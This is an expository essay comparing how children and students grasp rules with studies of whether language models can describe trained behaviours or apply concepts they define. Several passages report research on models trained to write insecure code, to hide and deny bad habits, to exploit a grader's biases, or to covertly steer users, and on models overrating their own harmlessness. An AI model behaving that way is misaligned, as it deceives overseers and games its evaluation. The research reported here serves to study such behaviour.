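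A child who quickly answers problems like 18 + 24 − 24 may not understand why the shortcut works. She may have noticed only that the answer is always the first number. An examiner could check by including 18 + 24 − 23. A child with that habit would say 18, while one who understands that subtraction undoes addition might say 19 almost as quickly.

### Drawing a house that does not exist

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's theory would explain why children can do something before they can say how they do it. She thought that children first master a skill as a procedure, which they run efficiently from beginning to end without access to its parts. Their minds then re-encode this knowledge, a process she called *representational redescription*, so that they can take the procedure apart and vary it. They can put the knowledge into words only after further re-encoding. Mastery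 therefore comes early in learning, and a child who performs perfectly may still have much to learn. In the *Précis of Beyond modularity*, a summary of her book on the theory, she says that children don't usually move through the stages in everything at once, so a child might be able to explain her arithmetic but not her drawing.

To test this, Karmiloff-Smith (1990), in *Constraints on representational change*, asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist. The children did the same for a man and an animal. By these ages children have an efficient routine for drawing a house, and the second request forces them to alter it.

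Younger and older children made different kinds of changes. *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* describes the younger children as leaving parts out or changing their size and shape, for example by drawing a house without a door or with oval windows. Children aged 8 to 10 also moved parts around and borrowed parts from other things, such as wings for a house or a horse's legs for a man. Karmiloff-Smith took this to show that the younger children were still tied to a fixed sequence of steps.

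Other researchers have confirmed the age difference but not the fixed sequence. *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility* reports that young children could make changes in the middle of a drawing when asked to draw a man with a beard or a strange man, and that they drew the parts in a less rigid order than Karmiloff-Smith had predicted. Picard and Vinter (2005), in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, reviewed the research and agreed that children get better at changing their drawings with age. They found conflicting results about the order of steps, but overall it seems to constrain children less than the theory supposed. They also noted that the wording of the request affects what children draw.

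That last finding suggests a simpler explanation for some of the results. A five-year-old who draws a house with oval windows may be able to add wings but think the windows are enough, since no real house she knows has them. The drawing task also doesn't test the last step of the theory, because nobody asked the children to say how they draw a house. Siegler and Stern's study is better evidence that people can use knowledge before they can report it, though explaining a delay of five sums hardly requires a theory with several stages.

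### Students who can state Newton's third law

Under Newton's third law, when one object exerts a force on another, the second exerts an equal force on the first in the opposite direction. When a lorry hits a small car, the car pushes on the lorry as hard as the lorry pushes on it. The car comes off worse because it is lighter, so the same force changes its motion more.

Most people find Newton's third law hard to believe. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, call the usual alternative the dominance principle, the belief that in any conflict the bigger or more active object exerts the greater force. Their inventory is a multiple-choice test in everyday language whose wrong answers express common beliefs like this one. Physics professors tended to think the questions were trivial until they saw their own students' scores.

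| Course | Students | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular | 612 | 27% | 48% |
| Arizona high schools, honours | 118 | 33% | 56% |
| Arizona State University, standard course | 139 | 52% | 63% |
| Arizona State University, preparatory course taught by Van Heuvelen | 116 | 34% | 63% |
| High-school honours class taught by Wells | 30 | 42% | 78% |

Guessing among five answers would give a score of 20%, and Hestenes and colleagues regard 80% as the level at which a student thinks in Newton's terms. The last two courses used new teaching methods built around students' existing beliefs. Wells helped write the inventory, which is a reason for caution about his class's results, although he and his colleagues say he took care not to teach to it.

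Many of the students who failed these questions could recite the law. *Who needs Physics Education Research!?* (Hestenes, 1998) reports that nearly 80% of the students in a typical university course could state the third law at the start, but that, according to the inventory, fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. Hestenes mentions these figures only in passing and does not say how he collected the statements. But by then he knew of inventory results from more than 20,000 students, and the low scores after conventional teaching were not confined to his university. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998), a survey of about six thousand students, also cites earlier research in which conventional courses barely changed students' everyday beliefs about motion.

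The physicist David Griffiths doubted whether a multiple-choice test could support such strong conclusions. He showed that someone could use a valid physical argument to defend any of the answers to one question about combined forces. Hestenes replied that the researchers had interviewed students about their answers and found nobody who understood the physics but got that question wrong. Its flaw was that too many students chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. Across the inventory, students fairly often chose correct answers for mistaken reasons, and those who had the relevant concept rarely chose wrong ones. If so, the scores overstate what students understand, and the gap between stating the law and understanding it is wider than the figures suggest.

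Further study does not always close the gap. Hestenes interviewed 16 first-year graduate students in physics about the questions they had missed, and only two had a perfect grasp of all the concepts. About a third of the rest could state Archimedes' principle, which gives the size of the upward force on an object in water, but did not know that the force arises because pressure increases with depth. Three confused Newton's third law with the balance of forces on a single object, and could not draw a correct diagram of the forces on two interacting vehicles. He questioned each of them until they saw that if one vehicle pushed harder than the other pushed back, the pair would speed up with nothing outside pushing them. All three then found and corrected their own mistakes.

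Many students know the law without believing what it implies about lorries, partly because they learnt it as a sentence. "For every action there is an equal and opposite reaction" is easy to remember, but it doesn't mention forces or specify that the action and the reaction affect different objects. Hestenes observes that students in examinations often respond to the form of technical language rather than its meaning. He and his colleagues add that students with moderate inventory scores can do well on ordinary physics examinations, where they put numbers into an equation. These students can apply what they have learnt to familiar exercises, as Amir can with the digit test, while still using the dominance principle everywhere else.

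### Failing and passing a test by description

A second-year pupil who solves 18 + 24 − 24 in a moment but doesn't mention cancelling fails a test that relies on her describing her method. Her teacher would be wrong to conclude that she had not found the shortcut, and would probably discover the mistake within a few sums. Quine's standard has the odd implication that the shortcut starts to guide her only once she can talk about it, even if nothing else has changed.

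Grammar learners who cannot state the grammar are different, because many of them do not know it. A teacher who hears "I don't know" can't tell at first which kind of learner she has. She can find out more by asking narrower questions, such as which letter could come next, in the setting where the learner uses the skill. She can also look for a different rule that would produce the same answers, and ask about that.

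Even so, failing to describe a behaviour is some evidence of not having grasped it, because people can often describe what they are doing as they learn to do it. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment by Rosenfarb and colleagues in which people earned rewards by pressing a button. For some, the rule was to wait at least five seconds between presses, and for others it was to press eight times. Most people described the rule accurately, and when they began to press correctly was closely related to when they began to describe the rule correctly.

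People can also describe a rule correctly without being able to apply it, and the physics students are the clearest example. Most of a class can state Newton's third law but not use it, though researchers who test language models sometimes assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. On Brandom's account of concepts, students who recite the law but infer that the lorry pushes harder have not yet grasped what it says, because they have not connected the sentence with the conclusions that follow from it.

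Dina's statement of the digit test is open to the same doubt, since she may have copied it from Amir. Her teacher would learn more by asking her whether 8,274 passes, given that 4,728 does. If Dina says yes because the digits are the same, without adding them up, she has used her statement of the test to reach a conclusion that nobody taught her to recite.

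## Whether language models can describe behaviours they were trained to perform

Dina's teacher cannot tell whether Dina worked out her statement of the digit test or picked it up from Amir. An experimenter has more control over what a language model learns, because she can fine-tune it on examples of a behaviour that include no description of it, and then ask the model what it does. The model can't have copied a correct answer from those examples, although it will have learnt the words for it earlier, from text that people wrote.

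### Rules, cities and functions

Early results were poor. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) made up simple rules for sorting strings of five words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, until it sorted more than 90% of new strings correctly under each of ten rules. Some of these strings were designed to catch a model that had learnt a slightly different rule, for example by including a misspelling or synonym of the key word. When asked to state the rules, the model failed on all 200 examples. Further training on correct explanations left its accuracy at zero for seven of the ten rules and raised it above 15% for only one.

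Sherburn and colleagues marked generously, accepting any rule that described the model's sorting over a wide range of strings, even if it wasn't the rule they had in mind. They also acknowledged the quus-like possibility that a model that sorts perfectly might be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a word they invented.

GPT-4 stated 72% of the rules correctly in a version of the test without fine-tuning, compared with 7% for GPT-3. But the prompt in this version contained the labelled strings, so GPT-4 could work out the rule from them as an outsider would. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that it could describe its own sorting.

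In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) removed the examples from the prompt and still got correct descriptions. They gave five cities code names, calling Paris "City 50337". Each training example stated only the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 km away, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, so identifying Paris takes several. After training on about 5,000 examples per city, GPT-3.5 consistently did better than a baseline on questions about which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there.

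In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained on short programs that applied a function with a random name to a number and printed the result. If the function divides by 3 and drops the remainder, a program might apply it to 19 and print 6. The training covered 19 functions but never included their definitions. The model could then write definitions for some functions and work backwards from an output to an input, but it failed to learn others. A model might answer "x + 14" for any function, so the researchers checked how often it gave the same definition when they asked about a different one.

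They also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, without letting the model reason in writing, and this worked less well than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model therefore probably combined its examples during training, rather than recalling them when asked and working out the function on the spot. In this respect it did better than Maya, who would need to reread her list of numbers to say what they have in common.

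### Risk-taking and insecure code

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe their own behaviour, which is a little different from describing a function called *f*. They fine-tuned some models to take the riskier of two options in various imaginary situations, typically a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. The training examples did not label either option as risky. When asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, one of these models answered "Risk-seeking". Other models were trained to write computer programs with security flaws, also without any comment on the flaws, and they described their code as insecure.

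*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with smaller models whose weights are public. The researchers asked models trained to take risks to choose between the words "risk" and "safety", to guess how they had been fine-tuned, and to rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100. All the answers fitted the training, as did 82% of the answers from models trained to write insecure code. The researchers also trained models to play a game in which the model tries to make an unsuspecting user say a secret word. When asked about the word, these models gave a fitting answer 72% of the time if it was "ring" and 68% if it was "spring".

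To test whether a model's self-description reflects its training, researchers can compare versions of the same model that were trained differently. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models harmful on subjects well beyond those in the data, then on data known to reverse this. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model and the retrained versions rated themselves. A model that always described itself as a typical AI assistant would have given the same rating at every stage.

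Outside such experiments, models asked about themselves often seem to describe a typical AI assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine existing tests. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, across many school and university subjects. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. Models scored 0.04 when given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when shown the exact test questions, but the same models scored 0.28 when asked instead about "capable AI agents in general". Averaging what *other* models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at 0.35. The models also made themselves look better than they were, predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI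 agents in general. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

The two sets of results are compatible. Betley tested whether models that had acquired one strong and unusual habit would mention it. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a much more detailed forecast of how a model's behaviour varies from one situation to the next. Many people could tell you that they are cautious with money, but not which of forty situations would make them most cautious.

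An informal example shows how easily an experimenter can overrate a description. *A Novel Emergence of Meta Awareness in LLM Fine Tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten replies. The first letters of each reply's lines spelt HELLO, but no reply mentioned this. The author's question to the model itself began with that word: "hello. What's special about your response pattern?" In the second line of its answer, the model explained that every line started with the next letter of "Hello".

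At that point the model had written only an H and an E, so it had little of its own text to work from. But the question began with "hello". *A Novel Emergence of Meta Awareness in LLM Fine Tuning* reports that without this greeting, the model gave the explanation no earlier than the third line. A reader found that ordinary GPT-4o would also spell HELLO and point it out if told to watch the first letters of its lines, and that it switched to HOWDY when the question began with "howdy". When the author tried less common words, the fine-tuned model needed far more examples even to reproduce the pattern, and had not managed to describe it. The case is striking, but the description may have been a good guess.

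### A model that stops mentioning garlic

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) found almost the opposite of what Betley and colleagues had found. Agarwal trained a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learnt by imitating 900 recipes in which a program had replaced the five ingredients with substitutes. Another wrote its own recipes and received a higher reward the more of the five it left out. Agarwal never told either version that the ingredients were banned.

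He then tested them on 100 other dishes. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model, which he tested once.

| Test | Untrained | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

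In the last row, the untrained model scored 0.48 even though it had no ban to report, because it sometimes happened to name butter or sugar when asked what a chef would use but it would avoid. Agarwal also tried a reward that depended on whether the question was about the model or about a chef. That version went back to using the banned ingredients almost everywhere, yet got the highest score for reporting, 0.76. The fall from 0.48 therefore doesn't measure a loss of self-knowledge. The experiment does show that two models acquired a reliable habit without becoming able to state it.

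The second row of the table suggests why. A cook who avoids garlic can still tell you that a French chef would use it, but these models had mostly stopped naming the ingredients for anybody. They seem to have learnt to keep certain words out of their answers. That habit makes it hard to report the behaviour, because saying "I avoid garlic" requires the word "garlic".

Agarwal considered the objection that a model can hardly be expected to describe itself if its training included no self-descriptions. He added 20 questions and answers to the training, each answer naming all five ingredients, but the score stayed at 0.16. The examples helped when he told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. It named at least one in 43% of answers, compared with 19% without the added examples, though the untrained model did so in 65%.

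He also found that the model's answers to "what ingredients would you personally use?" predicted with 87.8% accuracy which of the five would be missing from its recipes, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. He concludes that the model can use its constraint and answer a direct question about its choices, and fails only when it has to list what it avoids. That conclusion is shaky because listing the ingredients one would use is very close to writing the recipe, so the model may have done the same thing twice. The figures are also odd, because garlic was missing from only 19% of recipes in this part of the study, which does not fit a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time.

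The study used one small model and one subject, so it does not refute the results on risk. But it shows that a model can follow a rule almost perfectly without being able to state it.

### Reports that need training of their own

Other researchers have accepted that models often don't describe what they have learnt, and have tried to train them to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each to behave in some peculiar way. One played down safety problems when talking about cars, and another brought tidal pools into any conversation. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own peculiarity when asked. They tested the same adapter on copies whose peculiarities had not been used to train it.

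With the adapter, copies of a model with 14 billion parameters correctly described such new behaviours 77% of the time, compared with less than 10% without it. Shenoy and colleagues also tested an adapter on 56 copies of a larger model from another research project, each of which had a hidden bad habit and had been trained to deny it. With the adapter, 50 of them described their habit correctly at least once. Another model had 52 habits that all exploited the biases of an automatic grader. With an adapter, it described 16 of them but never stated that it was trying to please the grader.

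A model's report on its own behaviour can still be evidence if the model was trained to give such reports. Similarly, adjusting a thermometer against known temperatures makes its readings on new patients more trustworthy. But the instrument must also work on cases outside the adjustment, including healthy patients, and the adapter does badly on the equivalent cases. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the behaviours it had learnt to report, it tended to describe those behaviours anyway. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested it on seven hidden behaviours. Its rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the behaviour, and where it failed, more than 95% of its answers described a wrong one.

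It is harder to say whether a trained report is evidence that the model grasps what it does. The adapter might bring out knowledge the model already had, or it might be a separate reader inside the model. Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation because very small adapters also work. Adding the same fixed list of numbers to the activity of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. An addition that small has little room for descriptions of many different behaviours, so most of the information must already have been in the model. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, which would require access to facts about oneself that the training data could not supply.

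Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new adapter for each model. First they measure how the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning examples differs from its activity on ordinary questions. The adapter then keeps the activity close to that difference while the model answers general questions about itself. They had to add a second component because the first could make a model that had learnt to reply in French answer in French when it should have described the habit in English. When they used random differences of the same kind instead, the models gave no correct reports. They also say that the reports followed what a model had actually acquired and did not merely repeat its fine-tuning examples. This check matters because the method uses those examples.

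Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but their behaviour also shifted, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

### One direction behind the choice and the answer

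Why did the risk-taking models describe themselves correctly without any of this help? One explanation makes their success look much less impressive. At each layer of a language model, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. Fine-tuning could change this list in a different way for every input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in several of these experiments it hardly did. It mostly added the same thing each time:

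h′ = h + αv.

Here *h* is the original activity, *v* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers call a direction, and α sets how strongly it is added. Fine-tuning a model to play safe added much the same direction whether the model was choosing between two options or reading about the Battle of Trafalgar. The words that fitted this direction best included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. ("Clarinet" was also in the top ten.)

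Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code and to the secret-word game. Instead of the usual fine-tuning, they added a single direction, chosen to make the trained behaviour as likely as possible. The table shows the percentage of answers that fitted the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Full fine-tuning | One added direction | Direction from the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 10% |
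| Writing insecure code | 82% | 87% | 22% |
| Making the partner say "ring" | 72% | 66% | not tested |
| Making the partner say "spring" | 68% | 61% | not tested |

The last column is a useful control because it shows that not every interference makes a model report that it writes insecure code. But the other columns support a deflationary reading in which training strengthens something like *risk* inside the network. This makes the model choose gambles, and also makes it more likely to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The answer is correct, but the model need not have registered anything about its own choices.

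If a model grasps what it does, we would expect its behaviour and its report of that behaviour to have a common cause, so a common cause is not in itself a reason to deny that the model understands. When a child says that she ignored both 24s in 18 + 24 − 24, her report is some evidence of understanding because it comes from the same discovery that let her answer quickly. We should be suspicious of reports that have a separate source, such as the physics students' recitation of Newton's third law, which had no connection with how they expected lorries to behave.

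The deflationary reading is also damaging because the wrong kind of common cause could produce a correct answer. A drug might make people reckless and also bring words about danger to mind. Asked to describe himself in one word, someone who had taken it might well say "risky". He would be right, but only because the drug happened to affect his actions and his words in the same way. In Agarwal's models, a common cause seems to have the opposite result, because keeping the word "garlic" out of recipes also affects how the models describe their cooking, and this spoils the report.

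Experimenters could separate the two kinds of cause by asking a risk-taking model what a cautious person would choose. If it answers that she would gamble too, the added direction is affecting what it says about choices in general, just as the training against garlic affected what the models said about chefs. Experimenters could also check whether the model's other answers fit its self-description. A model that calls its code insecure should advise a hospital not to run it and predict that a security expert would find faults in it. Brandom would look for inferences like these before crediting the model with meaning anything by "insecure". One-word answers and ratings provide little evidence of such inferences.

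Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk, which other parts of the network used for many purposes, and that fine-tuning merely found it. If so, the model may have a good grasp of risk, but it didn't acquire it by choosing gambles. Similarly, an adult who placed a run of bets and was then asked how he had been betting would have learnt something about his betting but nothing about what risk is. If the suggestion is right, self-description should also be harder where no such representation exists. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learnt to do this almost perfectly, but it could not report that its behaviour depended on a trigger.

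One result is harder to explain on the deflationary reading. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, cites an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models to make choices by weighing several attributes. The weights were random numbers, and the models could report them accurately without seeing any of their own choices. An arbitrary set of weights does not correspond to any ready-made concept. A defender of the deflationary reading could reply that there was one direction for each attribute, but would still have to explain how the models turned the strengths of those directions into numbers.

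Lindsey draws the opposite conclusion from the single direction. He argues that if a model can report a tendency that exists only because someone added a direction to its activity, its report depends at least partly on access to its own internal state. Whether he is right depends on what counts as access. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between naming an added concept and reporting that something was added. The experimenters add a direction for a concept such as *bread* and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. It is unsurprising that the model can say "bread", since the addition may simply make that word more likely. Reporting that something was added is harder, because the model has to respond to a mismatch between its internal state and the rest of the conversation.

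Models can do this to a limited extent. Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the study, never claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none, under the standard wording of the question. It detected a modest share of the real ones, and no single direction explained which ones it detected. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one concept's direction from the other's, and injected the result, then its exact opposite. The model detected both in 23% of pairs. A direction that just made "yes" more likely could not explain this, because its opposite would have made "yes" less likely.

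The answer "risk" looks like naming rather than detection by the standard of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The question about the model's fine-tuning comes closer to testing detection, but its wording revealed that there was something to find and that it concerned lotteries. An open question such as "has your behaviour changed in any way?" would be a better test, and most models do badly on such questions without an adapter.

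### Adding 36 and 59

All these experiments ask a model to describe *what* it does, not *how* it does it. The best-known example of a model explaining how comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main parallel pathways. One estimates the answer's rough size, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

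This is the method children learn at school, and it gives 95, so the model correctly described a rule that its answer fits. But the description is false as an account of what happened inside the network, where the researchers found no step in which anything was carried. The model had presumably learnt to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learnt to add by getting sums right.

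People also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, and no one can report what their brain cells were doing. But a pupil who says she carried the 1 usually did, so if she gets a sum wrong, her teacher can look for a forgotten carry. Someone who relied on Claude's explanation would also look for a forgotten carry, but the method Claude actually used seems more likely to get the last digit right and misjudge the size of the answer.

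We can conclude less from the example about whether the model understands addition. On the ability view, the model's false account of its method is one failure alongside the many things it can do with sums. If understanding depends on how the model produces the answer, the pathways matter and the account is irrelevant. The false account matters most to someone who expects a learner to give reasons. But even Brandom requires only that a speaker can justify the answer, and the schoolbook method does justify 95.

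The same distinction limits what the fine-tuning experiments can show. "Risk-seeking" describes a pattern in a model's choices, and a model could produce that pattern by comparing the sizes of the prizes or by preferring whichever option mentions a chance. Lindsey describes the weights in Plunkett's experiment as part of the internal process behind the decisions, but even these could belong to several different calculations that lead to the same choices. A researcher can check a description of the pattern just by collecting more of the model's choices, but has to look inside the network to check an account of the process, as Lindsey and Gurnee did with the sum.

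## Language models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

The models trained to take risks learnt a behaviour before they had to describe it. With most concepts, language models learn the description first, because their training text is full of definitions. A model asked what a haiku is will answer that it is a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. The models often could not, and the researchers concluded that exams written for people may be poor tests of models.

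### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an examiner can test whether someone understands haiku without asking about every possible one, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake. Similarly, a teacher does not need a question to rule out quus, because no real pupil means that by "plus".

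To state this formally, let X be the set of all strings of text that bear on a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

which assigns 1 to every string that is valid on that reading and 0 to every other string. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have, including their mistaken ones. A set of strings S is a *keystone set* if

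for every f in H, if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who is right about every string in S is right about the whole concept. The set must also be minimal, meaning that if any string were removed, a person could be right about all the others and still misread the concept.

Suppose the pupils at one school misunderstand "divisible by 3" in only two ways. Some look for a final 3, 6 or 9, and others think the digits must add up to exactly 3, 6 or 9. A computer program makes a different mistake, classifying any number in the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 as divisible by 3.

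| Interpretation | 48 | 35 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| Pupils: the last digit is 3, 6 or 9 | no | no | no |
| Pupils: the digits add up to exactly 3, 6 or 9 | no | no | no |
| Program: the number is in the multiplication tables | yes | yes | no |

For these pupils, the number 48 is a keystone set on its own, because only a pupil with the correct interpretation says yes. The program also accepts 48, but it wrongly accepts 35 and rejects 57. The question about 48 works for the pupils because of the mistakes they make, but the program makes different ones. Asking about 57 would have exposed the program's error, though a program with some other odd rule might have passed.

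Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Keystone questions are a valid test of models if models can interpret a concept only in the ways people do. Without that assumption, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions should still score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But examiners usually want to know what a learner can do outside the examination.

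### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It is then asked to complete a poem whose first line ends in "out" and whose third line is "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ...". "About" would fit, but GPT-4o chooses "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answers that they don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would answer this way. That may be too strong, because the other two lines end in "frost" and "lost", which sound rather like "soft", and a careless person could match the wrong lines.

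The main experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. They marked fairly strictly, requiring a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, to give both the rhyme scheme and the metre.

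The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. They *classified* examples by saying whether each was an instance of the concept, *generated* new examples that met extra conditions, and *edited* examples so that they became instances or stopped being instances. The potemkin rate is the error rate on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The published version's main table prints 0.44 for classifying, but its more detailed table gives 0.55, which is also the average of the seven models' rates.)

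The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The other two rates are for tasks that can't be done by guessing, such as writing a haiku, so the researchers left them unscaled, and 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong.

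*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the doubling "seems like a way to inflate the numbers". Adjusting for guessing is reasonable, because a 27% error rate is poor on questions where guessing gives 50%. But printing adjusted and unadjusted rates side by side is confusing, and a reader who halves all three will understate the errors in generating and editing, which were not doubled.

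### Other reasons for failing the tasks

A model could fail these tasks for reasons that have little to do with the concept. The results by subject help show where this is likely. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers across the seven models, without the doubling.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
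| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models did best at classifying examples and worst at generating them. One task was to invent a game in which two players have three options each and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Sometimes all the numbers in the game also had to be different. A student who understood Pareto optimality might still need several attempts on paper. The literary tasks had conditions such as avoiding adjectives or including the word "gravity", and forgetting one of these doesn't show that a model misunderstands paradox. Each model also generated only one example per concept, so its rate for game theory is based on at most nine answers.

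The pattern is reversed for psychological biases. Models did much better at writing their own examples than at classifying the ones they were given, and the quality of the labels may be part of the reason. The models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists, hired through a freelancing website, judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided the label. If they split two to one, a model that agreed with the dissenter was marked wrong. Using experts and a majority vote is sensible, but it doesn't make a debatable case of catastrophising clear-cut. When models wrote their own examples, they could choose obvious ones.

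The most important objection is that people who can define a concept may not be able to use it. Many physics students can state Newton's third law and still expect a lorry to push a car harder than the car pushes back. A correct definition may therefore not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she had applied it a few times. They therefore simulated stricter keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. Among models that did better than chance, the share of concepts on which a model then answered ten more questions correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which the researchers call a modest gain. But ten correct answers in a row is a high standard, since a learner who is right 91% of the time would meet it on only about 40% of attempts.

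People might also fail the tasks, and the researchers did not test a comparison group. They reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, a model correctly defines a slant rhyme as a pair of words that sound similar without fully rhyming, then offers "glow" and "leather". Some of the failures are clearly as strange as the researchers say, but hand-picked examples can't show what proportion of the 40% are like this. Giving the same questions to a few dozen students could have settled it.

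### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a mistaken but consistent idea of it, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate queries, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. As before, they doubled the rate of disagreement so that guessing scores 1, and they called the result *incoherence*. It averaged 0.22, so the models' answers disagreed about 11% of the time.

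The researchers also used a procedure that needs no human markers. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. If the model answered correctly, it wrote five more questions on the same concept and answered them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error added. The same model then graded the answers without being told which were supposed to be correct. The error rate in grading was 31%, which the researchers doubled to give 0.62. The table gives both results for some of the models, without the doubling.

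| Model | Contradicted its own example | Graded its own answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 33% |
| All nine models | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the grading result as a lower bound on potemkin understanding. A model that rejects its own answer must have got either the answer or the grade wrong, but the test misses wrong answers that the model marks as right. In their example, a Claude model correctly defines second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then invents two people, one whose great-grandfather was the brother of the other's great-grandfather, and calls them third cousins. When grading this answer, the model marks it wrong. The answer was right, because two brothers' children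 are first cousins, the brothers' grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins.

The model made a mistake, but many people who know what a third cousin is would also lose count of the generations. Failing to spot a subtle error may also be a failure of proofreading. The procedure gives a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every mistake comes from misunderstanding, which is doubtful. In the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever contradicted its own examples but was the worst at grading, so the two tests probably measure different weaknesses.

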